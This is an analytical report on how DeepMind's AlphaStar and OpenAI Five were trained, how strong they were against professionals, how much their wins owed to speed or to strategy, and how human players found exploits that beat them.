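### Why trial and error rarely finds air units

All these methods improve strategies that an agent already tries, but they do little for a strategy that it never carries out properly. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training will discourage aircraft before the agent learns to fly them.

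In a 2020 master's thesis, David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind, gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can become invisible and attack an opponent who lacks the right defences. The player has to scout those defences, construct a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research invisibility, and then switch it on and off at the right moments. Missing any step leaves the player worse off than not trying the strategy at all. If the strategy takes five unusual decisions and an agent makes each in one game out of a thousand, it will make all five in the same game once in 10^15 games.

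OpenAI had met the same obstacle when its agents learned to avoid the monster Roshan, so it weakened the monster in some training games. StarCraft has too many such strategies to handle one by one. DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge, a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

AlphaStar therefore stayed tied to human play throughout reinforcement learning, in two ways. The first was a penalty that grew as the agent's action probabilities moved away from those of the policy copied from human players. If human players build aircraft in 5% of similar situations, an agent that never does so receives a small penalty even while it is winning. This keeps the agent trying unusual options until it has had a chance to learn to use them.

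The second was z. Before a training game, the program often drew a z from a human replay and gave the main agents extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it. One pseudo-reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the replay's, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the replay had "worker, depot, barracks" and the agent built "worker, barracks", the distance was 1. Another counted the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in only one of the two games. Each type of pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time. When none was active, the agent had more freedom to find out which strategies won. When AlphaStar played people online, DeepMind gave it no z, so it picked its own openings.

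### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data contributed by training agents with different amounts of it. The ratings below use an Elo scale on which a bot that never acts is rated 0 and a 400-point lead means winning about 73% of games.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
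| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the copied policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest bot in the game. This result contradicts *AI and Wargaming* (2020), which states that reinforcement learning alone learned to play StarCraft II at a high level and needed human games only to reach Grandmaster.

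Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning appeared only when the agent kept drawing on human strategies while it learned. An agent that started with the copied policy and then learned without the penalty or z gained only 84 points over pure imitation. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380 points, and adding z raised it by a further 140.

The experiment was small, though, with only one map and one race. Each agent trained for 10^10 steps, which takes a little over two days at AlphaStar's usual speed, while the full agents trained for about 19 times as long. The agent without human data also had no substitute for it, such as the rewards for intermediate goals that OpenAI Five used. The rating of 149 therefore doesn't prove that learning StarCraft II from nothing is impossible, but it does rule out AlphaStar's own methods finding its strategies without human help in anything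 like the same time.

Liu (2021) built a small version of the system and makes a related criticism in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*. Liu counts three uses of human data (the starting policy, the rewards for following z, and the penalty) and argues that the last two push the agent to imitate people instead of exploring. This seems only half right. The penalty and z did restrict the agent, but agents without them had much lower ratings, probably because free exploration in StarCraft mostly leads to bad play.

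### A league of opponents

An agent also needs good opponents, and playing only against its latest version isn't enough. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that favours rock could learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time without getting better overall. OpenAI Five limited this problem by occasionally playing against older versions of itself. Fictitious self-play addresses it more thoroughly by having the agent face all earlier versions equally often, but this wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time.

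DeepMind's alternative, prioritized fictitious self-play, chooses opponents according to how hard they are. If x is agent A's win rate against opponent B, the probability of facing B is

f(x) / (sum of f over all opponents), usually with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

Take three opponents, against which the agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games, and let p be 2:

| Win rate | (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share with x(1 − x) instead |
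|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The agent plays most of its games against the opponent that usually beats it. If one opponent out of several hundred had found a rare but effective attack, equal sampling would hardly ever select that opponent, and the agent could have an excellent average record while remaining helpless against it. The last column shows an alternative rule that favours evenly matched opponents. DeepMind used this rule for struggling agents, since an agent learns little from losing every game.

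Better sampling still depends on someone in the league finding the attack. DeepMind compares the solution to a player who practises with friends. A useful friend doesn't need to be good against everyone and may just keep attacking the player's weak spot. The league had 12 agents in training, four for each race:

- **Main agents** (three) had to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% went to past main exploiters and to old versions of main agents that they could no longer beat.
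- **Main exploiters** (three) trained to beat the current main agents. Once one beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the policy copied from human players.
- **League exploiters** (six) looked for strategies that would beat every past player in the league. After saving a copy, they had a 25% chance of the same reset.

Saved copies stayed in the league as opponents but didn't train further. The 12 agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors, and produced almost 900 saved players. Each time an exploiter was reset, it began its search for a new attack from ordinary human play, which is another use of human data that Liu doesn't count.

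### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league in the same small setting they used to test the human data. For each version of the league, they rated the main agents and scored the league as a whole. The league score, called relative population performance, measures how well one league does against another when each plays its least exploitable mixture of agents.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
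|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters added 284 points to the main agents, a substantial gain but smaller than the 520 points that separate an agent with the penalty and z from one with only the human starting policy.

A second comparison used main agents alone and varied how they chose their opponents:

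| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Simple self-play is rated almost as high as the mixture, but the rating measures only average strength and misses a weakness shown in the last column. On average, an agent trained by simple self-play had an earlier version of itself that it beat in only 46% of games.

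The researchers also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, while only about 200 involved main agents alone. Part of this difference arises because the league had more exploiters than main agents. Han and colleagues calculate that each main agent contributed about 86 saved players, so roughly 260 of the almost 900 players were main agents. That makes about 40 times as many possible trios with an exploiter as without one, far too few to explain the 15,000 to 1 ratio of cycles. The exploiters were specialists that beat some players and lost to others, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

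Agents in a league can also learn to beat only each other. To check for this, the researchers trained separate agents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as early flying units or a rush that builds cannons beside the opponent's base, and kept them out of the league. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a steadily growing share of these separate agents. This is good evidence that the main agents became harder to surprise with strategies people already knew, but weaker evidence about ones nobody had thought to include.

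### Refinement or discovery?

Reinforcement learning and the league took AlphaStar from above 84% of ranked players to above 99.8%, so it learned a great deal that imitation hadn't taught it. People who studied its games disagree about whether this included new strategy.

DeepMind reported that, early in the 14-day league that produced the January 2019 version, the agents favoured risky rushes. They later dropped these and developed other strategies, such as building more workers than a base would normally have, or sacrificing two aircraft to disrupt the enemy's economy. The professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who lost to that version, said that it used strategies he hadn't thought of before. *SCC* (2021) describes a later agent that also learned from human games first and found strategies its developers had not seen in human play.

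Liu, however, watched 90 replays of the final AlphaStar and found that the agent for each race used nearly the same strategy every time. As Zerg, it opened with a second base and then attacked with Ravager units in 93.3% of games.

Both descriptions could be accurate. League training can improve a known opening and then lead agents to play little else, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever wins most often. AlphaStar also played these games without a z, so the narrow range shows what it played by default, and it may have been able to play other strategies if given one.

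Han and colleagues' experience suggests that a league doesn't automatically produce varied strategies. They first copied AlphaStar's setup, but with 6,300 simultaneous matches instead of 192,000. Their agents kept getting stronger, but after five days the league still contained few distinct strategies, and z had less and less effect on the main agent. They had to add more human knowledge, so they started some exploiters from policies trained on replays of one particular unit or strategy. They also wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as which building to upgrade after seeing signs of an air attack. An agent makes that decision perhaps once in thousands of steps, so it takes a very long time to learn by trial and error. At AlphaStar's scale these additions might have been unnecessary.

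The forum post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* argues that AlphaStar doesn't really do strategy. A human strategist thinks, "If I did X, then they could do Y, so I'd better do something else." According to the post, AlphaStar doesn't represent this kind of causal reasoning. Instead, many agents evolve together, and when one starts doing Y, the agents that do X begin to lose and change what they do.

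This describes the training correctly. Over 44 days, the league found replies to each strategy by playing them, and the main agents' policies changed in response. A finished agent can avoid X without considering Y. But the post infers what the network lacks from how its games look, and a network trained against exploiters might also have learned to anticipate their replies.

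## How well did they play, and how much of it was strategy rather than speed?

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Four months later, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions. A program can win such games by making better decisions, or by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person can. Judging how much each contributed requires looking at the match conditions and what the programs did during the games, as well as the scores.

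### AlphaStar's record

The December games were played under narrow conditions, all on one map and with both sides playing Protoss. DeepMind counted MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO was a Zerg professional playing his second race. AlphaStar could see everything near its units anywhere on the map at once, while a human player sees one screenful plus a small overview map. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) counts 11 different agents over the ten games and a later exhibition game, which MaNa won. Because the agent changed every game, neither player could learn one agent's habits and use them in the next game.

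In the summer of 2019, DeepMind tested a new version on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. This version played all three races on four maps, had to move a camera to see details, and worked under a stricter limit on its actions. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they didn't know when they were facing it. The final agents played 30 games with each race:

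| Race | AlphaStar's rating (MMR) | Expected win rate against TLO |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

The last column is based on Vinyals and colleagues' rating formula, in which a player rated r beats one rated r′ with a probability of about Φ((r − r′)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They checked their method on TLO's 200 most recent games, which gave him a rating of 6,334.

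These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server and in Grandmaster, a league for the top 200 players in each region. This is below world-champion level, since even the Protoss agent had a slightly lower rating than TLO, and MaNa ranked higher than TLO. With thirty games, the standard error is roughly 130 points, so the Protoss agent and TLO may have been equally strong, but the Zerg agent's gap of 500 points is too large to be chance.

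### OpenAI Five's record

After losing to professionals in August 2018, OpenAI Five won its next 12 games against professional teams, as listed by Berner and colleagues:

| Date | Opponent | Result | Length of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 32 to 49 minutes |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24 to 28 minutes |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17 to 32 minutes |
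| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38 and 21 minutes |

OG held the title because it had won The International, the biggest annual Dota 2 tournament, in 2018, but it was no longer the consensus best team. Irpan (2019), writing the day after the match, cited a ranking that placed OG about 11th. He didn't think this mattered much, since earlier game-playing systems that reached semi-professional level had needed only more training to improve further. OpenAI Five's unbroken run against four teams supports him, although all 12 games used a reduced set of heroes.

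OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, some before play had properly begun. Without those games, the system still won 99.0%.

### Who was faster in a fight?

DeepMind attributed the December wins to better decisions, and cited actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of how fast a player issues commands. AlphaStar averaged 277, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. But these averages include many commands that do nothing, and TLO's was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys. Five days after publishing the numbers, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

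Korzekwa, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, looked at what the players' commands did. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than he did (180 against 270) and had a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably won the game, where it kept its army bunched together, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and used special abilities to lift others off the ground and disable them.

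To find out how fast people act in combat, Korzekwa reviewed 15 replays of games between professionals, chosen to include exceptionally fast players. These players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Excluding repeated clicks and orders to buildings, he found nobody who clearly exceeded 450 in combat. One professional won a game with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and it made no wasted clicks.

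Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won the games because of its speed, but that this is hard to prove. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software misplaced some events by a few seconds, a large error for a five-second window. The gap he found is probably too large for these errors to explain. A second post by Irpan (2019) also accepts some of the criticism of AlphaStar's speed and view of the map.

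A former semi-professional player, replying to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that skill in StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so complaining about speed misunderstands the game. This is a reasonable description of a good player, but it doesn't help to explain AlphaStar's wins. An agent can be excellent at choosing targets within half a second and still be mediocre at choosing what to build for the next five minutes.

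DeepMind also trained an agent that had to use a camera, and reported that it became almost as strong as the others on an internal leaderboard. This suggests that the whole-map view was not essential. The result provides little evidence about speed, because the camera agent played against other fast agents.

### A slower AlphaStar

For the Battle.net test, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 separate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, though the game's APM counter counts them differently. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also chose in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events. For enemy units outside its camera view, it received little more than their owner and position.

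Vinyals and colleagues compared the APM of these agents with that of human players:

| Race | Average, AlphaStar | Average, humans | 99.9th percentile, AlphaStar | 99.9th percentile, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

AlphaStar's numbers are lower throughout, but this comparison has the same problem as the one in January. The fastest human burst in the Zerg games was 4,199 APM, or 70 commands a second, which a player can only produce by holding down a key. The table doesn't isolate speed in combat, which is what matters. Korzekwa's informal check is more useful. He looked at replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar on Battle.net and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, which occurred outside fights.

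TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, wrote that the new version had "excellent and precise control" but didn't feel superhuman. When he attacked in several places, it sometimes missed something, which he attributed to the camera. TLO co-authored the AlphaStar paper, so he wasn't an independent judge, but he had played the December version and noticed the difference.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any group of units wherever they were on the map, and it received exact values for things a human has to estimate or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit can fire again.

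Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different APM limits, in the same small setting as their other tests. Stricter limits made the agents significantly weaker. More surprisingly, looser limits also made them weaker. The researchers suggest that a faster agent may spend more of its training refining unit control and less learning varied strategies. But each agent trained under its own limit from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how the December agents would have done if someone had slowed them down just before they faced MaNa.

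Speed may explain only part of the difference between AlphaStar's ratings before and after the new limits. DeepMind had estimated the agents that beat MaNa at close to 7,000 MMR, about 700 points above AlphaStar's best result on Battle.net, but that estimate came from an internal league playing one race on one map.

The Battle.net result is therefore better evidence of good strategy than the ten straight wins. AlphaStar had lost most of its speed advantage but still beat nearly everyone, including many players who could issue commands faster. However, it no longer looked better than the best professionals.

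### What OpenAI Five could see and how fast it reacted

A Dota 2 player controls only one hero, so reacting quickly helps more than issuing many commands. OpenAI Five observed the game every fourth frame, so it took up to four frames to notice a new event, then four more to compute a response. Its total reaction time was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217.

People take about 250 milliseconds to respond to a visual signal in laboratory tests, and Berner and colleagues expect them to be slower during a game. So OpenAI Five's advantage in a single reaction was fairly small. It had been larger in June 2018, when the system reacted in 80 milliseconds. The Register (2018) reports that OpenAI slowed it to 200 milliseconds before that August's matches. Irpan thought the system had once played in a way no human could copy, but that by the OG match it looked like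 a player with very good mechanics.

OpenAI Five had a larger advantage in reading the game. At every step it received the health, position and equipment of every visible hero, while a human has to click on things to find out. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) pointed out that it could also calculate the exact range of its attacks. The fog of war limited its view just as it limits a human team's, so The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) is wrong to claim that it could see the whole map.

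Human players usually retreat when their hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five often kept attacking and seemed to judge very well when the risk was worthwhile. Some of this apparent courage probably came from having exact numbers, since a player who always knows everyone's health and range can judge the risk much more accurately.

Early evidence suggests that execution alone does not explain OpenAI Five's wins. To earn gold from a creep, a hero has to land the killing blow, a basic mechanical skill that takes careful timing. The commentator Blitz estimated that the June 2018 version was only about as good at this as the median Dota player. According to OpenAI, the same version won two of its first three games against each of two teams, an amateur team in the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional team in the 99th, though those games left out important parts of Dota 2.

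### Decisions that OpenAI Five didn't make

Even in the final version, hand-written rules made several decisions that a human player makes:

| Decision | How OpenAI handled it | Strategy removed |
|---|---|---|
| What to buy | a fixed list for each hero, plus simple rules for consumable items | a lot |
| Which abilities to improve first | a fixed order for each hero | some |
| Which items to keep ready for use | roughly the most valuable ones | little |
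| How to use the courier, which delivers items | a set of rules | little |
| Which heroes to know | 17 of the game's 117 | a lot |

OpenAI also banned a few items that let a player control several units at once.

Purchases are one of the main ways to respond to an opponent. A player who keeps dying to magic can buy protection against it, and a player facing an invisible enemy can buy something that reveals it. OpenAI Five followed its list whatever its opponent did. The lists also gave it strategic knowledge it hadn't learned, because OpenAI's staff had written them carefully with help from a human player's guides. A standard order of abilities works well for most heroes in most games, so scripting that order removed less strategic choice. The other two scripts mostly dealt with logistics.

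The hero limit was probably the most important restriction. Seventeen heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full set. Professionals spend years learning which heroes work together and which ones counter them, and most of OG's knowledge of this was useless in the match. Irpan also regretted the limit because strategies that work among 17 heroes may not work in the full game, so people can learn less from them.

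OpenAI's evidence on how hard it would have been to add heroes is mixed. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower than with 17, but the experiment covered only the early stages of learning. When OpenAI tried to expand the main system to as many as 25 heroes, its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks, but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match against OG. OpenAI hadn't worked out why. The second result is more relevant to the match because it involved an agent that was already strong.

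The hero draft also gave OpenAI Five an advantage before the first game began. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG picked an unorthodox line-up to exploit what it saw as the system's weaknesses, including its handling of early ambushes. OpenAI's drafting program calculated that OG's first pick raised OpenAI Five's chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%, and that the next two picks raised it further. These estimates came from games OpenAI Five had played against itself, so they depended on OG using its heroes the same way. If they were roughly right, some of the advantage in that game came from the draft, the only stage at which OpenAI used explicit search.

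### Strategic behaviour

The network still controlled where the heroes went, when they fought and what they attacked. Early in training, it put large group fights ahead of collecting gold. If the fights went well, it won in under 20 minutes, but if it fell behind, it had no way to recover and lost slowly. Later versions still took group fights, but when they were behind they avoided them and gathered resources. They also learned to concentrate gold on their strongest heroes. In June 2018, the system had instead given a lot of early gold and experience to supporting heroes, who normally get little.

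Other differences from human play lasted to the end. OpenAI Five moved its heroes around the map more often and readily used items and powerful abilities that people tend to save for a better moment. Irpan noticed that it also spent gold early in the game to revive dead heroes immediately, but wasn't sure whether this was a good idea or just odd play.

Such choices are hard to separate from execution. In the first game, OG was slightly ahead after 18 minutes, with 19 kills to 16, according to The Register. Around then, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its own five in the middle lane and marched on OG's base. Its estimated chance of winning rose to 95%. Quick reactions and exact information must have helped it win the fight. But using the enemy's absence to destroy buildings is a strategic decision that a slower team could also have made.

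That suggests a rough test: a behaviour counts as strategy if it would also work at human speed. Some of the behaviour clearly passes. Like OpenAI Five, professionals concentrate gold on their strongest heroes, and they had independently arrived at its tactic of giving up their own easiest lane to control the opponents'. Blitz said that an earlier OpenAI bot had changed how people approached one-against-one games, because everyone had to adapt to its faster style. Building more workers than usual, as AlphaStar does, takes only a few extra commands, so speed doesn't explain it.

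Other choices depended on how well the agent could control its units. Irpan points out that AlphaStar showed how strong Stalkers (Protoss ranged ground units) can be, but that they seem to need extremely good control. An agent that controls them better than any human will learn to build a lot of them, which may be the wrong choice for everyone else.

The rules had a similar effect on OpenAI Five. Until August 2018, each of its heroes had a private courier that enemies couldn't kill. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), this produced the system's high-pressure style, because the couriers kept bringing healing items and the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to the normal single courier six days before publishing that account, but the final version of OpenAI Five still relied heavily on group fights. Some of this preference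 may have been left over from the old rules.

Professionals who played AlphaStar and OpenAI Five mostly commented on the systems' decisions. TLO said that AlphaStar took well-known strategies and "turns them on their head". MaNa was struck by how human its style looked, and said the games made him realise how much he relied on forcing opponents into mistakes. Blitz, who played against OpenAI Five in 2018, called it "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

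These players could tell unusual decisions from fast clicking better than most people. But they were judging behaviour, and MaNa had just lost five games in which AlphaStar fought faster than professionals normally do. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG was less impressed by the strategy. He thought OpenAI Five had flaws in how it dealt with vision, the parts of the map each team can see. He said OG would certainly win at least one of five more games, and would start to win reliably over 50 games.

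## How did human players beat them?

OG never got the 50 games that N0tail talked about, but other people played OpenAI's programs many times. In 2017, visitors to a tournament played an earlier bot that played Dota 2 one-against-one. In April 2019, OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days. Both events exposed weaknesses that short matches against professionals had not. AlphaStar was never tested in this way.

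### The one-on-one bot of 2017

In one-on-one Dota 2, two heroes fight over a single lane, and a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI trained a bot for this format mostly through self-play and took it to The International in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat the leading professional Arteezy 10–0 on the Wednesday and Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0 the next day. Sumail called it unbeatable, but he then apparently won two of three games against the previous day's version.

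The bot had lost a game on the Monday to the professional Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when a nearby enemy uses abilities, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and healed himself with the wand and other items. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI had trained it on a few dozen sets of items, so the staff added Pajkatt's set and continued training.

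OpenAI also set the bot up at a live event, where players tried to beat it any way they could. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

The strangest was creep pulling. Each side's creeps normally appear near its base at regular intervals and walk down the lane until they meet the other side's creeps, which hold them up. To pull creeps, a player:

1. walked past the bot's outer towers to the place where its creeps appear;
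2. got the new creeps to chase the player's hero, and led them away from the lane;
3. came back for the next group, until dozens of creeps were following the hero around the map;
4. waited while the player's own creeps, with nothing in their way, wore down the bot's tower.

A player could win like this without fighting the bot at all.

The second exploit used two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which made the player's hero much faster than the bot at the start of the game. The player could chase the bot down for an early kill, then use that advantage to get another. In the third, which relied on skill, several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot in the opening moments by hitting it with three to five "razes", a damaging spell that is hard to aim, in quick succession. One player tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, but this failed.

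Creep pulling and the two items are the more worrying exploits, because people could copy them without being nearly as good as the bot. OpenAI expected to fix all three by training against them, as with the wand problem. But it recognised that this would not be enough for five-a-side Dota 2, where a program would constantly meet "totally weird and wacky situations".

OpenAI Five's developers made the training games more varied by changing the heroes' starting strength, speed and gold, and drawing both line-ups at random. They also randomly removed items from each hero's shopping list and added others, according to how often human players buy them for that hero. Berner and colleagues report that the finished agent coped well with people who bought a wide variety of items, so Pajkatt's trick would probably not have worked again.

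### Five defeats in August 2018

OpenAI Five lost five games to strong human teams in less than three weeks:

| Date | Winners | Length of game | How the teams got their heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | four current or former professionals and a commentator | 36 minutes | the audience picked OpenAI Five's heroes |
| 9 August | Team Secret | 49 minutes | draft |
| 9 August | Team Secret | 39 minutes | draft |
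| 22 August | paiN Gaming | 52 minutes | set in advance |
| 23 August | five Chinese veterans | 46 minutes | set in advance |

OpenAI Five first lost in the third game of a public match that it had already won by taking the first two. OpenAI asked the audience to choose the system's heroes for that game, and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before the game began, compared with 95% and 76.2% after the two earlier drafts. The estimate rose to 17% at one point during the game.

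A bad line-up alone can explain this loss, without any particular mistake in play. The human team had just lost two games, each in under 25 minutes, and a change of heroes was enough to reverse the result, so the earlier wins may have owed a lot to the draft.

PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quotes the view that nobody could beat OpenAI Five on mechanical skill, so a team would have to use the fog, its items and its heroes' abilities in unexpected ways.

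Team Secret, a leading professional team, played OpenAI Five in private four days later. The team surrendered the first game after 17 minutes, then won the next two. Berner and colleagues give the results but don't describe the games, so it is unclear what Team Secret changed. Losing quickly and then winning twice fits N0tail's theory of repeated play, but three games are too few to rule out luck.

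Berner and colleagues list 12 games that OpenAI Five played against people between June and August 2018. Human teams won the five longest, which all took more than 35 minutes, and OpenAI Five won the other seven in less than 32 minutes each. Game length may not explain the results, because surrenders shortened most of OpenAI Five's wins, and better teams would both survive longer and win more often. Still, the pattern fits Berner and colleagues' description of the early system, which fought constantly and had no way to recover once it fell behind.

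### The International

The last two defeats took place on the main stage of The International. A third party had chosen the heroes, so OpenAI Five couldn't gain an advantage in the draft.

paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team among the top 18 in the world, won the first game. In its report on the event, OpenAI wrote that the humans started strongly and that its system recovered somewhat in the middle of the game, then lost to "various high-level strategic pushes". Synced (2018) adds that OpenAI Five had more kills and slightly more gold in the middle of the game, but didn't press its advantage and kept losing towers. It also placed wards, items that reveal part of the map, in the wrong positions, and rarely left a lane to ambush an enemy in another.

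PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explains why a lead in kills can be misleading. Gold determines how quickly a team can buy upgrades, and destroying buildings or killing an important hero earns much more gold than repeatedly killing a weak one. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Synced reports that OpenAI Five was slightly ahead on gold too. It had trouble turning its lead into destroyed buildings.

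OpenAI Five made this worse by repeatedly going back to fight Roshan, a monster it had once learned to avoid. Killing Roshan sometimes gave an important hero an extra life. But according to an article carried by The Verge Today, the trips left the system's own territory undefended, and paiN used the time to establish itself there.

The next day, OpenAI Five lost to five stars of Chinese Dota, whom The Wire names as xiao8, BurNIng, rOtK, Ferrari_430 and SanSheng. OpenAI described a close game in which each side won some of the large fights. PC Gamer reports that both human teams also took time to toy with the bots by trapping them in situations they couldn't escape.

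The AI researcher Mike Cook, quoted in Computing's *OpenAI Five bots fall to professional Dota 2 players*, thought the bots were very good from moment to moment but said they "seem bad at macro-level decisions". The game against paiN supports this, although the article carried by The Verge Today says OpenAI Five also showed good judgement by readily giving up isolated heroes that a human team might have tried, and failed, to save.

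OpenAI said its system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had switched to the normal single courier only days earlier, but didn't think the switch caused the defeats. It blamed too little training, bugs and the remaining hand-written rules. It hadn't tested this judgement, and had expected the switch to make the system temporarily weaker.

Another problem, which Berner and colleagues described later, was that the team tried risky changes to the training settings in the last few days. The team suspected that its agent wasn't as good as the best humans and hoped for a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues concluded that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such settings, but they don't say whether the changes made the agent weaker.

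### What the Arena's 99.4% hides

The 12 wins that followed, ending with the match against OG, showed that OpenAI Five had improved a great deal, but not whether people could beat it once they had time to study it. OpenAI knew that clever strategies had worked against its one-on-one bot, and opened OpenAI Five Arena from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether they would work against the new system. Anyone could play, and the network stayed the same throughout. Irpan expected somebody to find a simple trick that worked, and thought that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

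OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games, with 7,215 wins and 42 defeats, but its win rate falls to 99.0% (4,075 wins in 4,117 games) without the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes up the two sets of figures by pairing 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate.

Even the lower rate mostly reflects teams that had little chance to learn. The 7,257 games involved 3,193 teams, an average of just over two games each, and the players ranged from amateurs to professionals. The rate could stay near 99% even if a few teams had worked out how to win almost every time.

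The 42 defeats came from 29 teams, although WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* wrongly reports that 42 teams beat the system. One team won ten games, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28, so at least 24 teams won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three in a row. That can't be right if 29 teams won, because it would require at least 44 human wins.

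Teams that beat OpenAI Five once did not reliably beat it again. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24% for the teams that won at least once. If this figure combines all their games, those teams played about 175 games and lost about 133.

News reports published during the event make it possible to see roughly how people's results changed:

| Stage of the Arena | Games | Human wins | Share won by humans |
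|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 games | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Up to a count of 1,923 to 9 | 932 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Remaining games | 5,325 | 33 | 0.6% |

The first human win took 459 games and just over six hours. People then won more often, but the numbers are small, and their win rate stopped rising after about the first 2,000 games. In the last stage, that rate would have been about 0.4% without the most successful team. Players shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord throughout, but there is little sign that this helped the average team.

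The team that won ten games in a row had almost certainly found a reliable method. A team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in 1.6 million attempts. To have even a 50% chance of such a run, a team would need to win about 93% of its games.

### How the winning teams did it

The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in another long game of about 45 minutes. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Vice's *We Will Win* that the early winners used every weakness they could find, including some in the scripted parts of the system, and gradually built up their resources. Most importantly, he said, they would "never engage Five in a fair fight". Nobody had yet beaten the system twice in a row, according to Brockman.

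The advice makes sense because OpenAI Five played best when all five of its heroes fought together, with exact information about everyone's health and range. A human team was most likely to lose if it fought them with all five of its own heroes.

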